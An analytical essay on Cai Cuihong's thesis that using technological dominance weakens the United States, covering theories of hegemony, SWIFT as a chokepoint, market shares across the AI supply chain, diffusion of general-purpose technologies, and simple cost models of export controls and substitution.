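# Technological hegemony and the paradox of super power: how control of advanced technology can weaken the state that holds it

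## What technological hegemony and its paradox mean

Technological hegemony is a state's dominance in key technologies, used to set the terms on which other states can act. For example, a state has it when its companies design chips that nobody else can match and its government decides which foreigners may buy them. Most writing that uses the term is Chinese and uses it to criticize the United States, though some of it is quite respectful of American dominance. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Is there an end to US technological hegemony?*, expected the American lead to go unchallenged for years.

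In *Technological Hegemony and the Paradox of "Superpower"*, Cai Cuihong (2019) argues that the United States wears away the power it wants to protect when it uses its technological dominance against others. Cai is a professor at the Center for American Studies of Fudan University in Shanghai, and her article appeared in July 2019 in *Frontiers* (人民论坛·学术前沿), a Chinese academic journal.

She published it during an American campaign against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. The US Commerce Department had cut ZTE off from its American suppliers for about three months in 2018. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot be sent controlled American technology without a licence. Adam Segal lists further measures in *Seizing Core Technologies*, from the Washington International Trade Association (WITA). Congress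 banned the Pentagon from buying network equipment from either company. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, proposed making it harder for small carriers to spend a federal subsidy on their equipment. American officials also pressured other governments, including Australia's and Canada's. Cai's abstract names neither company, but her keywords include "U.S.-China trade friction", and the measures she describes fit the campaign closely.

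### The argument of 2019

Cai's English abstract, at fewer than two hundred words, states her claims without giving evidence. She first writes that technological hegemony has become the strategic choice of the leading Western countries, and that American policy is consistent and government-wide, with many departments starting parts of it. Others describe the Huawei affair in the same way. In *美国对华5G技术战的实质与对华遏制总体战略* (roughly, "The essence of America's 5G technology war on China"), Wang Jing writes that the State Department, the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department worked together, using different tools at different stages.

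Cai sorts the means into four pairs without explaining them, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough. She pairs trade protection with technical barriers. Tariffs keep foreign goods out, as do standards that foreign makers cannot meet. She pairs economic sanctions with judicial intervention, the use of prosecutors and courts against foreign firms. She pairs technological blockade with "restriction of communication", which presumably means limits on exchange between scientists and students, since her remedy concerns cooperation in science and education. The last pair is policy coercion and technology alliances, in which a government presses other governments to shut out the same supplier and organises the willing ones into an alliance. On the frequency of sanctions, Tang and Liu (2025), in *霸权护持与制裁之网* ("Maintaining hegemony and the web of sanctions"), cite a standard collection of 177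 sanctions cases, of which the United States started 122.

Everything on Cai's list is something a government does to somebody. Merely being ahead is not on it.

She then claims that these measures fail to achieve their goal and that they weaken the United States. The two claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. A blockade might hold a rival back for ten years but lose the blockading state its best export market, or it might achieve nothing and do that state almost no harm. The paradox depends on the second claim, because a policy that only failed would be a waste of effort.

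Cai says that the United States weakens in four ways: its competitiveness declines, its supply chains become distorted, it loses soft power (the ability to get its way by attraction), and its alliance system weakens. Together these erode its hegemonic position. The first two harm industry, because a company barred from selling to its largest customer has less money for research, and its other customers start to worry about their own orders. The other two harm the country's standing with others. Alliances are both a tool of the policy and one of the things it damages, which makes sense if a government that recruits allies into a blockade also imposes losses on them.

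Cai's colleagues still make this case. In 新民周刊 (2026) (*Xinmin Weekly*, a Shanghai magazine), Song Guoyou, of the same Fudan centre, said that decoupling and blockade had made American research rigid, damaged the country's supply chains, slowed the renewal of its high-end technology and pushed up the cost of innovation. The quoted remarks include no measurements of these effects, though all of them could be measured. Song also attributed American decline to a cause unrelated to blockades, saying that research systems elsewhere have improved and the United States therefore attracts less of the world's talent.

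To avoid the paradox, Cai argues, big powers should curb their "instinctive thinking and impulse" towards technological hegemony and keep cooperating in science, technology and education, because technology promotes development only where there is openness. The abstract ends with a phrase from Chinese diplomacy, the "community of shared future for mankind". If the paradox is real, her advice also serves the hegemon's own interest, since an American government that lifted a blockade would be protecting its power.

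### "Super power" and the "great change"

In the article's English title, "superpower" means the exceptional degree of power that the United States has. The paradox is between that power and the policy meant to preserve it. The title is misleading because a superpower is ordinarily a state, so a reader could expect an article about the awkward position of being one. According to the abstract, technological hegemony weakens "the super power of the United States". In September 2019 Fudan posted the same abstract under a second English title, *Paradox between Technological Hegemony and Super Power*, which splits the word in two.

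The "age of great change" is a political phrase whose full Chinese form, 百年未有之大变局, means roughly "great changes unseen in a century". Zhang Yunling (2019), in *对“百年之大变局”的分析与思考* ("Analysis and reflections on the great change"), quotes it from Xi Jinping's speech to Chinese envoys on 28 December 2017. He also quotes a June 2018 speech in which Xi paired the upheaval in the world with China's best period of development in modern times. Zhang sees the largest changes in the balance of power, in the model of development (from industrialisation towards sustainability) and in technology, where he singles out artificial intelligence and the internet of things. Liu Jianfei of the Central Party School, in an essay on the news site Huanqiu, starts with the world economy, whose centre of gravity is moving away from the North Atlantic.

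Cai argues that technological hegemony backfires "in the era of global changes", so the paradox is a claim about the present, when rivals are rich and skilled enough to respond. The same methods may have worked well in the 1980s. But if the balance of power is shifting anyway, the United States would lose ground whatever it did, and a fall in its share of some market would not prove that blockades had backfired. Cai has since pointed to another cause of decline herself, writing with Wang in *Leading the tech revolution* (Cai and Wang, 2025) that China's rapid rise has intensified the relative decline of American hegemony.

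### Three senses of hegemony

How paradoxical is any of this? That depends on what hegemony is, and the word has at least three senses.

For many economists and American scholars of international relations, a hegemon is a state strong enough to maintain an international order and willing to pay for it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He attributed the depth of the 1930s slump to the lack of a stabiliser, since Britain was no longer able to play that role and the United States was not yet willing to. A stabiliser keeps its market open to goods that others cannot sell, continues lending when private lenders stop, and provides cash in a panic. Kindleberger preferred to call this leadership, and later writers built "hegemonic stability theory" on his argument. On this view, a hegemon's position depends on providing these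 services, so if it closes its market and cuts off its customers, other states can be expected to stop deferring to it.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that dominance in the leading technological sectors brings the economic and political advantages that sustain a hegemon, and that power shifts away from it as its techniques spread to less developed societies (summarised in Fang and Zhang's *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, 2025). This is a problem for Cai's remedy of open exchange, which is one of the main ways techniques spread. Openness would also erode the hegemon's lead, so the hegemon would have to judge whether it would lose ground more slowly with openness or without it.

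A second tradition comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. For Gramsci, a ruling class has hegemony when the people it rules accept its view of the world as common sense, so it mostly doesn't need to use force. Robert Cox applied the idea to international relations in the 1980s. For Cox, a powerful state's order is hegemonic when other states see their own interests in it and its rules seem universal. Under this definition, a state that has to use threats and blockades has already lost some of its hegemony, which makes Cai's paradox nearly true by definition and therefore less interesting.

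The Chinese word for hegemony is 霸权 (*baquan*), which means domination. The character 霸 (*ba*) referred to the overlords who imposed themselves on the other states of ancient China, and Mencius used it for a ruler who relies on force while pretending to be benevolent. The preamble to China's constitution opposes hegemonism along with imperialism and colonialism. Scholars use the word for analysis as well as for blame. Tang and Liu start from a conflict between the hegemon, which wants privilege, and other states, which want autonomy, and derive from it how severely the United States will sanction different states. A state that challenges the United States in neither norms nor strength faces symbolic sanctions. A state that challenges it in only one of these faces sanctions that leave room for a bargain, and a state that challenges it in both faces sanctions meant to exhaust it. Wu and Shen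 (2025), in *被围困的全球化* ("Globalization besieged"), define technological *hegemonism* entirely by conduct, as the leading state's use of suppression and containment to hold back its competitors.

Cai's claim is most informative when hegemony means dominance used to set the terms for others, which is *baquan* without the condemnation. Domination can work, and empires have lived off it for centuries. So anyone who holds that American technological domination defeats itself needs to explain how, and evidence could show that explanation to be wrong.

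### Leadership and authority

Being ahead in technology is a separate matter. Huawei's equipment was good and cheap, yet the United States banned it and many other countries followed. Fang and Zhang begin from the puzzle of whether China or the United States was the technological leader in this case.

They argue that a state is the leader in a technology when it sets and enforces the rules, standards and frameworks and finds others willing to accept them. A state that only has better products is merely "leading". They compare Usain Bolt, whom other sprinters did not regard as their leader, with Sebastian Coe, who won two Olympic golds and later ran the sport's governing body. Others can also buy or copy a technology without following the state it came from. Toyota's engineers studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery in order to compete. Germany dominated the nineteenth-century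 chemical industry, but its way of working, with highly trained chemists and small batches, did not spread widely abroad. The Americans turned chemical engineering into a discipline and became the leaders.

A state can therefore have many customers even when hardly anyone follows its lead. Fang and Zhang also say, citing other work, that the American ban on Chinese technology may harm American leadership of the liberal economic order. This is close to Cai's point about soft power, though they raise it as a possibility and do not test it.

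Shen Yi and Gong Yunmu (2023), in *技术权威与数字时代的国际技术竞争* ("Technological authority and international technological competition in the digital age"), describe a related idea. A state has technological authority when others follow its technical path and rules without bribes or threats, because they gain more than they would by going alone. What a state can achieve depends on its technical resources and the size of its home market. A state with plenty of both can lock in its technical path, which Shen and Gong consider the best position and the one that takes the fewest resources to maintain. A state with a large market but weaker technology can still spread its regulations, as the European Union does. A small country with strong technology works through international organisations, and a small country without it relies on the authority of its allies.

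Shen and Gong test the scheme on mobile telephony. In the first generation, the United States had the most influential standard, but other rich countries built their own, and the world ended up with eight incompatible systems. They consider the American bid for authority a poor one. In the second generation, the Europeans agreed on a common standard, GSM, and 103 countries had GSM networks five years after its commercial launch. In the third generation, the American company Qualcomm held about 1,400 patents on the underlying technique, and American authority was much more secure.

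The Qualcomm case fits the definition poorly, though, because the company's conduct looks a lot like coercion. In 1998, by Shen and Gong's own account, Qualcomm told European manufacturers that they could not use its patents unless Europe's standard merged with the American one. Ericsson had to settle a year later. Followers usually gain something from an arrangement and also lack a decent alternative, so the difference between authority and hegemony is probably one of degree.

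Shen and Gong say that others keep following a leader only while they benefit and the order seems reasonably open and fair. This condition matters more for Cai's thesis than their typology does, and it suggests a mechanism that Cai's abstract leaves out. A blockade shows every follower, including those it does not target, that the leader can withdraw the benefits. Some then follow less willingly, and the leader has to use threats to get cooperation that used to be voluntary.

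### From the hegemon's losses to everyone else's

Cai has returned to the subject several times. Cai and Li (2024), in *全球数字治理赤字* ("The global digital governance deficit"), count "digital hegemonism" among the failures of global governance, along with digital protectionism and digital imperialism. Cai's fullest recent statement appeared in 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's flagship journal. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily published an English translation with commentary, *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*.

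In that article, Cai uses "digital hegemony" to mean the conversion of a few countries' digital advantages into a systemic force for dominating the global order. The American version rests on key technologies, platforms, data, and rules and standards. Cai divides the technologies into layers, starting with Qualcomm's phone chips and SpaceX's Starlink satellites for connection, followed by Nvidia's processors for computing power, the operating systems of Google, Apple and Microsoft, and, at the top, the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The platforms include app stores, search engines and clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Data accumulate as people use the platforms, and the US government promotes its rules and standards in trade talks and technical bodies.

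OpenAI and Google are *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable AI models of their day. A frontier developer's *host state* is the state where it is based and whose law it is subject to, here the United States. Cai treats the companies and their host state as a single actor, which the newsletter describes as a weakness of the article.

Cai's account of who is harmed has changed since 2019. She now lists five harms, which fall on other countries or on the world at large. American dominance erodes other countries' digital sovereignty (their ability to run and govern their digital systems without another state's consent), widens the development gap, creates distrust, tilts global governance towards rich countries, and crowds out non-Western cultures. Almost the only harm she mentions that might also reach the United States is higher defence spending, which she says all parties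 face. In 2019 Cai asked big powers to restrain themselves, but in *Qiushi* she asks the international community to be vigilant and to defend its digital sovereignty, while still praising open cooperation.

The two articles describe dominance as behaving in opposite ways. In the 2019 article, technological hegemony fails at its purpose and consumes itself. In the 2026 article, its four pillars reinforce one another. Platforms gather data, data improve the technology, and better technology brings more users to the platforms. Export controls and similar barriers also succeed in this account, in that they keep delaying the countries trying to catch up. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because selling a service to the world strengthens the seller's position while refusing to sell may weaken it, and the same state could be doing both at once. But it is hard for one theory to explain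 both why blockades fail and why they work, and Cai does not try to do so in the *Qiushi* article.

The audience explains part of the difference. Tracking People's Daily notes that *Qiushi* is written mainly for officials and policy people inside China, and reads the article as mobilisation, meant to justify the money China spends on replacing foreign technology and the commercial costs to Chinese firms. An argument that American hegemony is destroying itself would serve that purpose badly, because it would give readers a reason to wait. Cai writes in other tones for the foreign readers of *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper. *Damage control* (Cai, 2025) called for a comprehensive Chinese strategy to gain the initiative in technological competition. *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (Cai, 2026) proposed more channels between Beijing and Washington to reduce shared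 risks. She also uses the milder tone in Chinese. Her academic article *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?") argues that AI binds the two rivals together as well as dividing them.

### Using dominance and having it

All four harms Cai named in 2019 follow from things the United States does. If it did none of those things, and instead sold its leading technology to everyone at a fair price and never threatened to stop, would the lead be safe to have?

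Restraint in trade policy may not protect the leading state, because some dangers come from having the technology at all. A rival may fear what the leader could do with it later, and spies have more to steal. A state that has built its economy and army around a powerful technology also has more to lose if that technology fails or slips out of control.

The paradox involves two claims that need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. The claim about use is that a state which exploits its technological dominance against others ends up with less power, meaning less ability to shape what they do. "Use" here covers denial and coercion, but not ordinary sales. It includes what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence, the exploitation of central positions in economic networks to spy on others or cut them off. The claim about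 possession is that holding the dominance makes a state less secure, meaning more exposed to serious harm, even if it never exploits the position. The effect described by the first claim could even reduce the effect described by the second, because if blockades wear down a state's lead, rivals will have less reason to fear that lead after enough of them.

The claim about use compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it is easy to support with bad evidence. A shrinking American market share is not enough, since Gilpin's diffusion and China's growth would produce one anyway. Nor is a Chinese programme to replace American parts, if Beijing had planned it before the parts stopped coming. It would count against the claim if the targets of a blockade still had no adequate substitute after many years, or if the blockading state's companies kept their lead in the restricted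 goods as well as they did in similar goods they could sell freely. It would also count against the claim if allies drew closer during the blockade when they had other options, or if the blockade harmed the rival much more than the state imposing it, because power is relative. A defender of the claim can answer that the real harm will come later. That is a fair answer for some years, since factories and research programmes take time, but unless the defender gives a date, no evidence could ever count against the claim.

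The claim that possessing advanced technology weakens a state is harder to test. Large, rich states attract spies and rivals whatever their technology, so a list of thefts from the United States shows little by itself. A better test follows the same two states as the technological gap between them widens or narrows. If the rival does not arm, spy or sabotage more when the gap is wide, or if it accepts the other's lead, it lacks the fear that the claim relies on. A theft or an accident shows that a lead can harm the state that holds it, but the claim holds only if such harm outweighs the protection the lead provides. A state that grew safer as its lead widened, with nothing else to explain it, would be a clear counterexample.

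## How control of a technology becomes power, and why it can last

The best chip designs in the world do not by themselves make a foreign government change its policy, yet both claims assume that a technological lead gives a state power over other states. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, gave the best-known account of how such a lead becomes power in *States and Markets* (1988). She distinguished relational power, the ability to make another state do what it otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to shape the arrangements everyone else has to operate within. A state with structural power often doesn't need to make threats, because others already use its currency, meet its standards and pay to license its patents.

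Strange named four structures. In security, power belongs to whoever can protect others or leave them exposed; in production, to whoever decides what people make, where and how; and in finance, to whoever creates credit. In knowledge, it belongs to whoever makes discoveries and chooses whom to share them with, and Strange thought much of this power came from refusing to share.

The structures support one another. American companies lead in AI partly because investors give them so much money. White House economists put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). The gap is smaller than it looks because private investment leaves out much of what China spends, as Haag (2025) points out in the Federal Reserve note *The State of AI Competition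 in Advanced Economies*. Researchers at Stanford found that Chinese local-government funds had put roughly $184 billion into AI-related firms over a decade.

### Hubs and what governments do with them

Strange's idea explains why a state with structural power gets its way, but it is vague about when the state can use its position to pressure others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) builds on her work to answer that question.

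Farrell and Newman start with how networks grow. A bank joining a payment system picks the one with the most members, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Operators route traffic through a few centres because this is cheaper. The people who run these centres also handle more business than anyone else and learn from it, so others connect to them to share what they know. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Even a challenger with a better service then has to persuade many users to move at once. Farrell and Newman argue that such inequalities persist, at least in the short to medium term, whereas earlier theorists of interdependence, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected them to shrink as the gaps in the network filled in.

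Companies build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it in two other ways. It can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government needs both authority over the hub and the laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States had these for finance. For the internet, it could make American companies hand over data, but it had no legal means of making them cut off another country. It also had little wish to do so, because it believed that an open internet served American interests. So for about twenty years it mostly showed the restraint that Cai recommends, and American platforms came to dominate much of the world outside China. This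 fits her advice, though the companies were also the first in those markets.

### SWIFT

SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send one another payment instructions, shows both effects. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. They based it near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. In 1977 it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

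Governments noticed what those messages contained. In 1992 an international body against money laundering asked for access, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed it. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, so it was hard to refuse again, and for years it secretly supplied data that the Treasury used to trace terrorist networks. Some European politicians objected when this became public, but the programme continued, partly because the Americans shared what they found.

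An American pressure group accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme, and a US Senate committee approved a provision that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March 2012 the European Union, which had its own worries about the programme, prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Iran's main banks, including the central bank, lost access to the international payment system, and regaining it became one of Iran's priorities in the nuclear negotiations. Farrell and Newman argue that Iran would have found other financial partners if the Americans and Europeans had been able to close only their own markets.

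They also doubt that either side could have done it alone. Europe's decision-making was too fragmented to act without American pressure, and the United States would have struggled against a united Europe, where SWIFT is based. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened to have Iranian banks cut off again. The EU objected, but SWIFT disconnected the banks.

Allied resentment over that episode did very little to weaken the hub for several years, although by Cai's reasoning the episode should have cost the United States its position. Germany's foreign minister called for independent European payment channels, and in 2019 France, Germany and Britain set one up for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. China and Russia have built their own messaging systems, but both are much smaller than SWIFT. In 2022 the EU used the same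 chokepoint against Russian banks.

### The layers of AI

AI depends on a chain of suppliers, and one or a few companies dominate most stages of it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes them using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and dominate the faster high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent them out, and frontier developers run models on them and sell access to the models.

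Some of the shares below are more certain than others. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. TSMC's share comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Nvidia's is a typical analysts' estimate from 2024 and 2025, and such estimates usually leave out the chips that Google designs for its own use. Google has since begun to compete with Nvidia and, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), now earns significant revenue by selling those chips to other data-centre operators. For models, the White House economists counted who had built the large ones, not who sells access to them. Their threshold of 10^23 computing operations in training is about the scale of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the count includes many models that are far from the frontier.

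| Layer | Main holder | Share | How fast access can end | Can it be stockpiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | About 80% or more of AI chips, 2024–25 | New sales at once; delivered chips keep working | Yes, but chips become outdated in a few years |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% of extreme ultraviolet machines | New sales at once; installed machines decline as parts and servicing run out | Machines and parts, up to a point |
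| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue, 2025 | As soon as it refuses orders | Only as finished chips |
| Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | About 70% of DRAM, 2026 | New sales at once | Yes |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | 61% of spending, third quarter of 2026 | Hours | No |
| Model access | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (US) | US built 154 of 331 large models, 2024 | Minutes | Closed models no, open-weight models yes |

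The last two columns follow from what companies sell at each layer. A buyer keeps a chip after an embargo. Cloud computing and access to a closed model are services that the seller has to provide each time, so the customer has nothing to store, as users of two Anthropic models found out in June 2026.

The layers where access can end fastest are also the easiest to replace. A company that loses one closed model can switch to a competitor's within days or run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) on its own machines, though it would lose some quality. In September 2026 the best closed model scored 58 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while Xiaomi of China claimed 46 for its own open-weight model, the highest of that kind. Replacing ASML's chipmaking machines would probably take many years. Withholding them therefore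 suits a government that wants to hold a rival back for a decade, while withdrawing a service is better for causing sudden disruption.

Much of the chain lies outside the United States, with lithography in the Netherlands, fabrication in Taiwan and memory in South Korea. Washington therefore needs those governments to cooperate or has to pressure their companies, much as it did with SWIFT. American law also covers some parts of the chain better than others. Export controls were designed for goods and technology that leave the country, and it has been less clear how they apply to a foreigner who rents an American computer from abroad.

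According to Haag, the United States controls 74% of the world's high-end AI computing, China 14% and the EU 4.8%. These are the figures most often quoted for the chain as a whole. The data run to July 2025 and cover only the supercomputers that researchers could observe, an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total. The observed American machines therefore amount to between 7 and 15% of world capacity, and the 74% holds only if the uncounted machines are distributed in the same way. They may not be, since Haag calls the Chinese data unreliable and adds that smuggled chips may lead to underestimates of China's capacity. The United States is almost certainly ahead, though, and in February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) expected it to keep its lead in data-centre capacity while Asia and the Middle East expanded. China leads in electricity, with about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity to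 America's 1,293, and in 2024 it added more than fifteen times as much as the United States did.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of cloud spending rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It was back to 61% in the third quarter of 2026, when Synergy put their shares at 26%, 19% and 16%. The companies gaining ground are mostly American too. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Oracle 4%, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, which brings the American share to about 72%, against 4% for Alibaba, China's largest provider. Customers in the United States account for only 44% of spending, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), so payments to American firms from customers in other countries must make up more than a quarter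 of the world's cloud spending.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A state could hold all these layers and still not become richer than its rivals. That depends on how technology turns into economic power, which two competing accounts try to explain.

The older account, which Gilpin's argument resembles, focuses on a few leading sectors. George Modelski and William Thompson set it out in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). New industries such as cotton textiles, steel or electronics appear in clusters, and the first state to dominate them collects monopoly profits until others learn to imitate it. Those profits pay for its navy and its influence.

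Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, matter most. They keep improving and are useful in almost every industry, but the benefits come only after businesses reorganise around them. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. The gains come late and are spread across the economy. They go to the state that gets the technology into the most workplaces, which may not be the one that invented it. To spread a technology this way, a country needs many competent engineers and good connections between its universities and businesses more than it needs a few geniuses.

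Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the second, in the decades around 1900, Germany led the world in chemicals, a classic leading sector, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. The older theory predicted that Japan would overtake the United States, and many people expected it to, but it did not. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. Japan also had a financial crash and an ageing population, and with only three cases it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to diffusion.

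The two accounts imply different strategies for a state that leads in frontier models. If the leading-sector account is right, the state should protect its lead, because its profits depend on being the only seller, and it will hold that position only briefly. If Ding is right, the lead matters much less than adoption by ordinary firms. A country whose models are a year behind could gain more than the leader if its hospitals and factories put them to use sooner. Withholding models from a rival would then achieve little if the rival's own were nearly as good, but withholding chips could still hurt it, because widespread use of AI takes a lot of computing.

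Ding's account also makes one of Cai's four harms less serious. A blockade that cuts American companies off from their Chinese customers reduces the monopoly profits that the older theory depends on. If the real gains come from using the technology at home, those lost sales matter less to the country's power.

It is hard to tell which country is ahead at spreading AI. National statistics collected by Haag show that 9.4% of firms use it in the United States, 12.2% in Canada and 19.8% in Germany, but the American survey asks about the past two weeks and the European one about the year. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that American adoption, measured by the same Census question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Chinese figures come from opinion surveys, one of which found 89% adoption in China and 53% in the United States. But Chinese media reported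 in March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle, as would be expected if diffusion had failed. In earlier work Ding argued that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

### The case that dominance lasts

In the 1980s many American scholars thought that the United States had lost its hegemony to Japan and Europe and that the world economy was disorderly as a result. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), Strange replied that the United States still led in all four structures and that the disorder came from how it used its power, such as when it ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting other countries.

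Strange agrees with Cai about American conduct but disagrees about its consequences. She argues that a hegemon can behave selfishly for decades while other countries bear most of the burden, because they have no alternative. Events in the 1990s mostly supported her view. But America's rivals in 1987 were Japan and West Germany, which depended on American troops for their defence. China does not, so the United States lacks power over it in one of the four structures, security. Strange's concept is also hard to test, because someone who wants to deny American decline can usually find a structure in which the country still leads.

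Sean Starrs argued in *American Economic Power Hasn't Declined—It Globalized!* (2013) that national accounts are misleading when companies produce abroad. An iPhone assembled in China counts as a Chinese export, though Apple takes most of the profit. So Starrs compared the profits of the world's 2,000 largest companies by nationality in 25 sectors. American companies had the largest share in most sectors, especially in advanced technology. Americans also owned much of the stock in large foreign companies.

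If Starrs is right, some of the usual evidence for decline is weak, because a country's share of world exports or production can fall while its companies earn more than ever. But his figures end before the campaign against Huawei began, so they provide a baseline for judging Cai's prediction but cannot test it.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College concede that America's lead has shrunk since the 1990s but argue that no other state comes close to its combination of military reach, wealth and technology. Using a method like Starrs's, they found that American firms earned more than half the profits in the world's high-technology industries, and that every other country's share, including China's, was below 10%.

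Four years after Cai's article, the collapse in competitiveness was not visible in profits, which is evidence against a strong version of her claim. A weaker version could still be true, because American firms might have earned even more without the restrictions. A loss of competitiveness could also take years to reduce profits, since a company can keep selling at high prices while its customers prepare to leave.

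A Chinese study comes closest to measuring power as Strange, Farrell and Newman understood it. In *大国战略竞争、网络化相互依存与全球价值链中的结构性权力* ("Great-power competition, networked interdependence and structural power in global value chains"), Wang Jinbo (2023) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences traced trade in value added among 62 economies from 2007 to 2021. Value added is the part of a product's worth that each country contributes, so an iPhone's American design counts as American. Wang defines a country's structural power as the sum of two parts, one for the value added it sends out and one for the value added it takes in. For each part, he divides the flow between the country and each partner by that partner's exports, takes log(1 + fraction), and adds up the results over all partners.

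China's share of exported value added rose from 3.2% in 2000 to 12.9% in 2021, while America's fell from 11% to 9.2%. China became the most central country as a supplier and in manufacturing, and the United States remained the most central as a buyer and in services. Wang also measured betweenness, the extent to which a country lies on the routes between others and could therefore interrupt them. American betweenness fell, then recovered, and ended about level with China's. Wang concludes that the United States is strong in eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected countries, but his own results put China higher on that measure.

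Wang dates the recovery to roughly the years of the trade war, when Cai's argument would predict a fall. Wang also reports that rivalry between China and the United States reduced the structural power of everyone in the network, and of suppliers more than buyers. Since China is the largest supplier and the United States the largest buyer, this would mean the conflict hurt China more.

The statistics behind this last result are doubtful. Wang measures the rivalry in three ways: by the tone of relations, by American perceptions of China and by whether the trade war had begun. Each measure has the same value for every country in a given year, so the separate effect his model includes for each year should already absorb it. In more than half of his comparisons, the three measures fit the data equally well to three decimal places, as one would expect if they all reflected the same differences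 between years. The regressions therefore provide little evidence about rivalry itself.

The maps of the network avoid this problem, but they weigh connections by money, which can understate the importance of a chokepoint. The few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML sells each year are a tiny part of world trade, but production of the most advanced chips would stop without them. Wang calls the United States the single centre of chip design and manufacturing equipment, but he takes this from other scholars. His data also end in 2021, a year before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

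## Export controls and the substitutes they provoke

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China. This was an export control, a legal limit on supplying a good, technology or service to foreigners. If Cai is right, controls like this one reduce US power. They could do so most directly through substitution, in which the target builds or buys an alternative. The seller then loses the customer and can no longer threaten to cut it off.

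Most countries that depend on foreign technology never build a substitute, because it costs too much. A simple model shows how a single cut-off can lead such a country to build one.

### When a substitute is worth building

Suppose a country relies on a technology that the seller's government could withhold. Let q be the chance in any one year that it does so, D the loss from a year without supply, T the number of years for which the country will need the technology, and K the cost of developing its own. If the country stays dependent, it can expect to lose q × D × T. Building a substitute pays when

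q × D × T > K

In an invented example, D = 100, T = 10 and K = 300. If the country sees a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 × 10 = 50, so spending 300 on a substitute isn't worthwhile. If the seller's government then cuts it off once and the country raises its estimate to 50%, the expected loss rises to 500 and building the substitute is worthwhile. The country breaks even when the yearly chance is 30%.

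Restoring the supply may not reverse the decision. The technology is as good as it was before, but the buyer now knows that the seller is willing to cut it off, and will probably not go back to assuming a 5% risk. Other customers who saw this happen may also raise their estimates of the risk.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to build a substitute. If that takes five years, the substitute protects the country for only the last five of the ten years. Even after a cut-off it saves 0.5 × 100 × 5 = 250, which is less than it costs. So a control on something very hard to copy can hurt the target for years without provoking a substitute. Governments and companies may also disagree about whether a substitute is worth building. A Chinese internet company would rather buy from Nvidia whenever it can, but Beijing also has to consider the army and the rest of the economy, so its D is larger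 and it may pay for a substitute that no company would fund.

The controlling government gains time and gives up revenue and leverage. For that government, the control pays when

V × G > R × Y + L

Here V is the value of holding the rival back for a year, G the number of years gained, R the revenue lost each year, Y the number of years the loss lasts, and L the value of the threat the government loses once the target has a substitute. With V = 100, G = 4, R = 20, Y = 10 and L = 100, the gain is 400 and the cost 300. If the rival catches up after two years, the gain is only 200 and the control was a mistake. Cai in effect predicts that the cost will usually exceed the gain.

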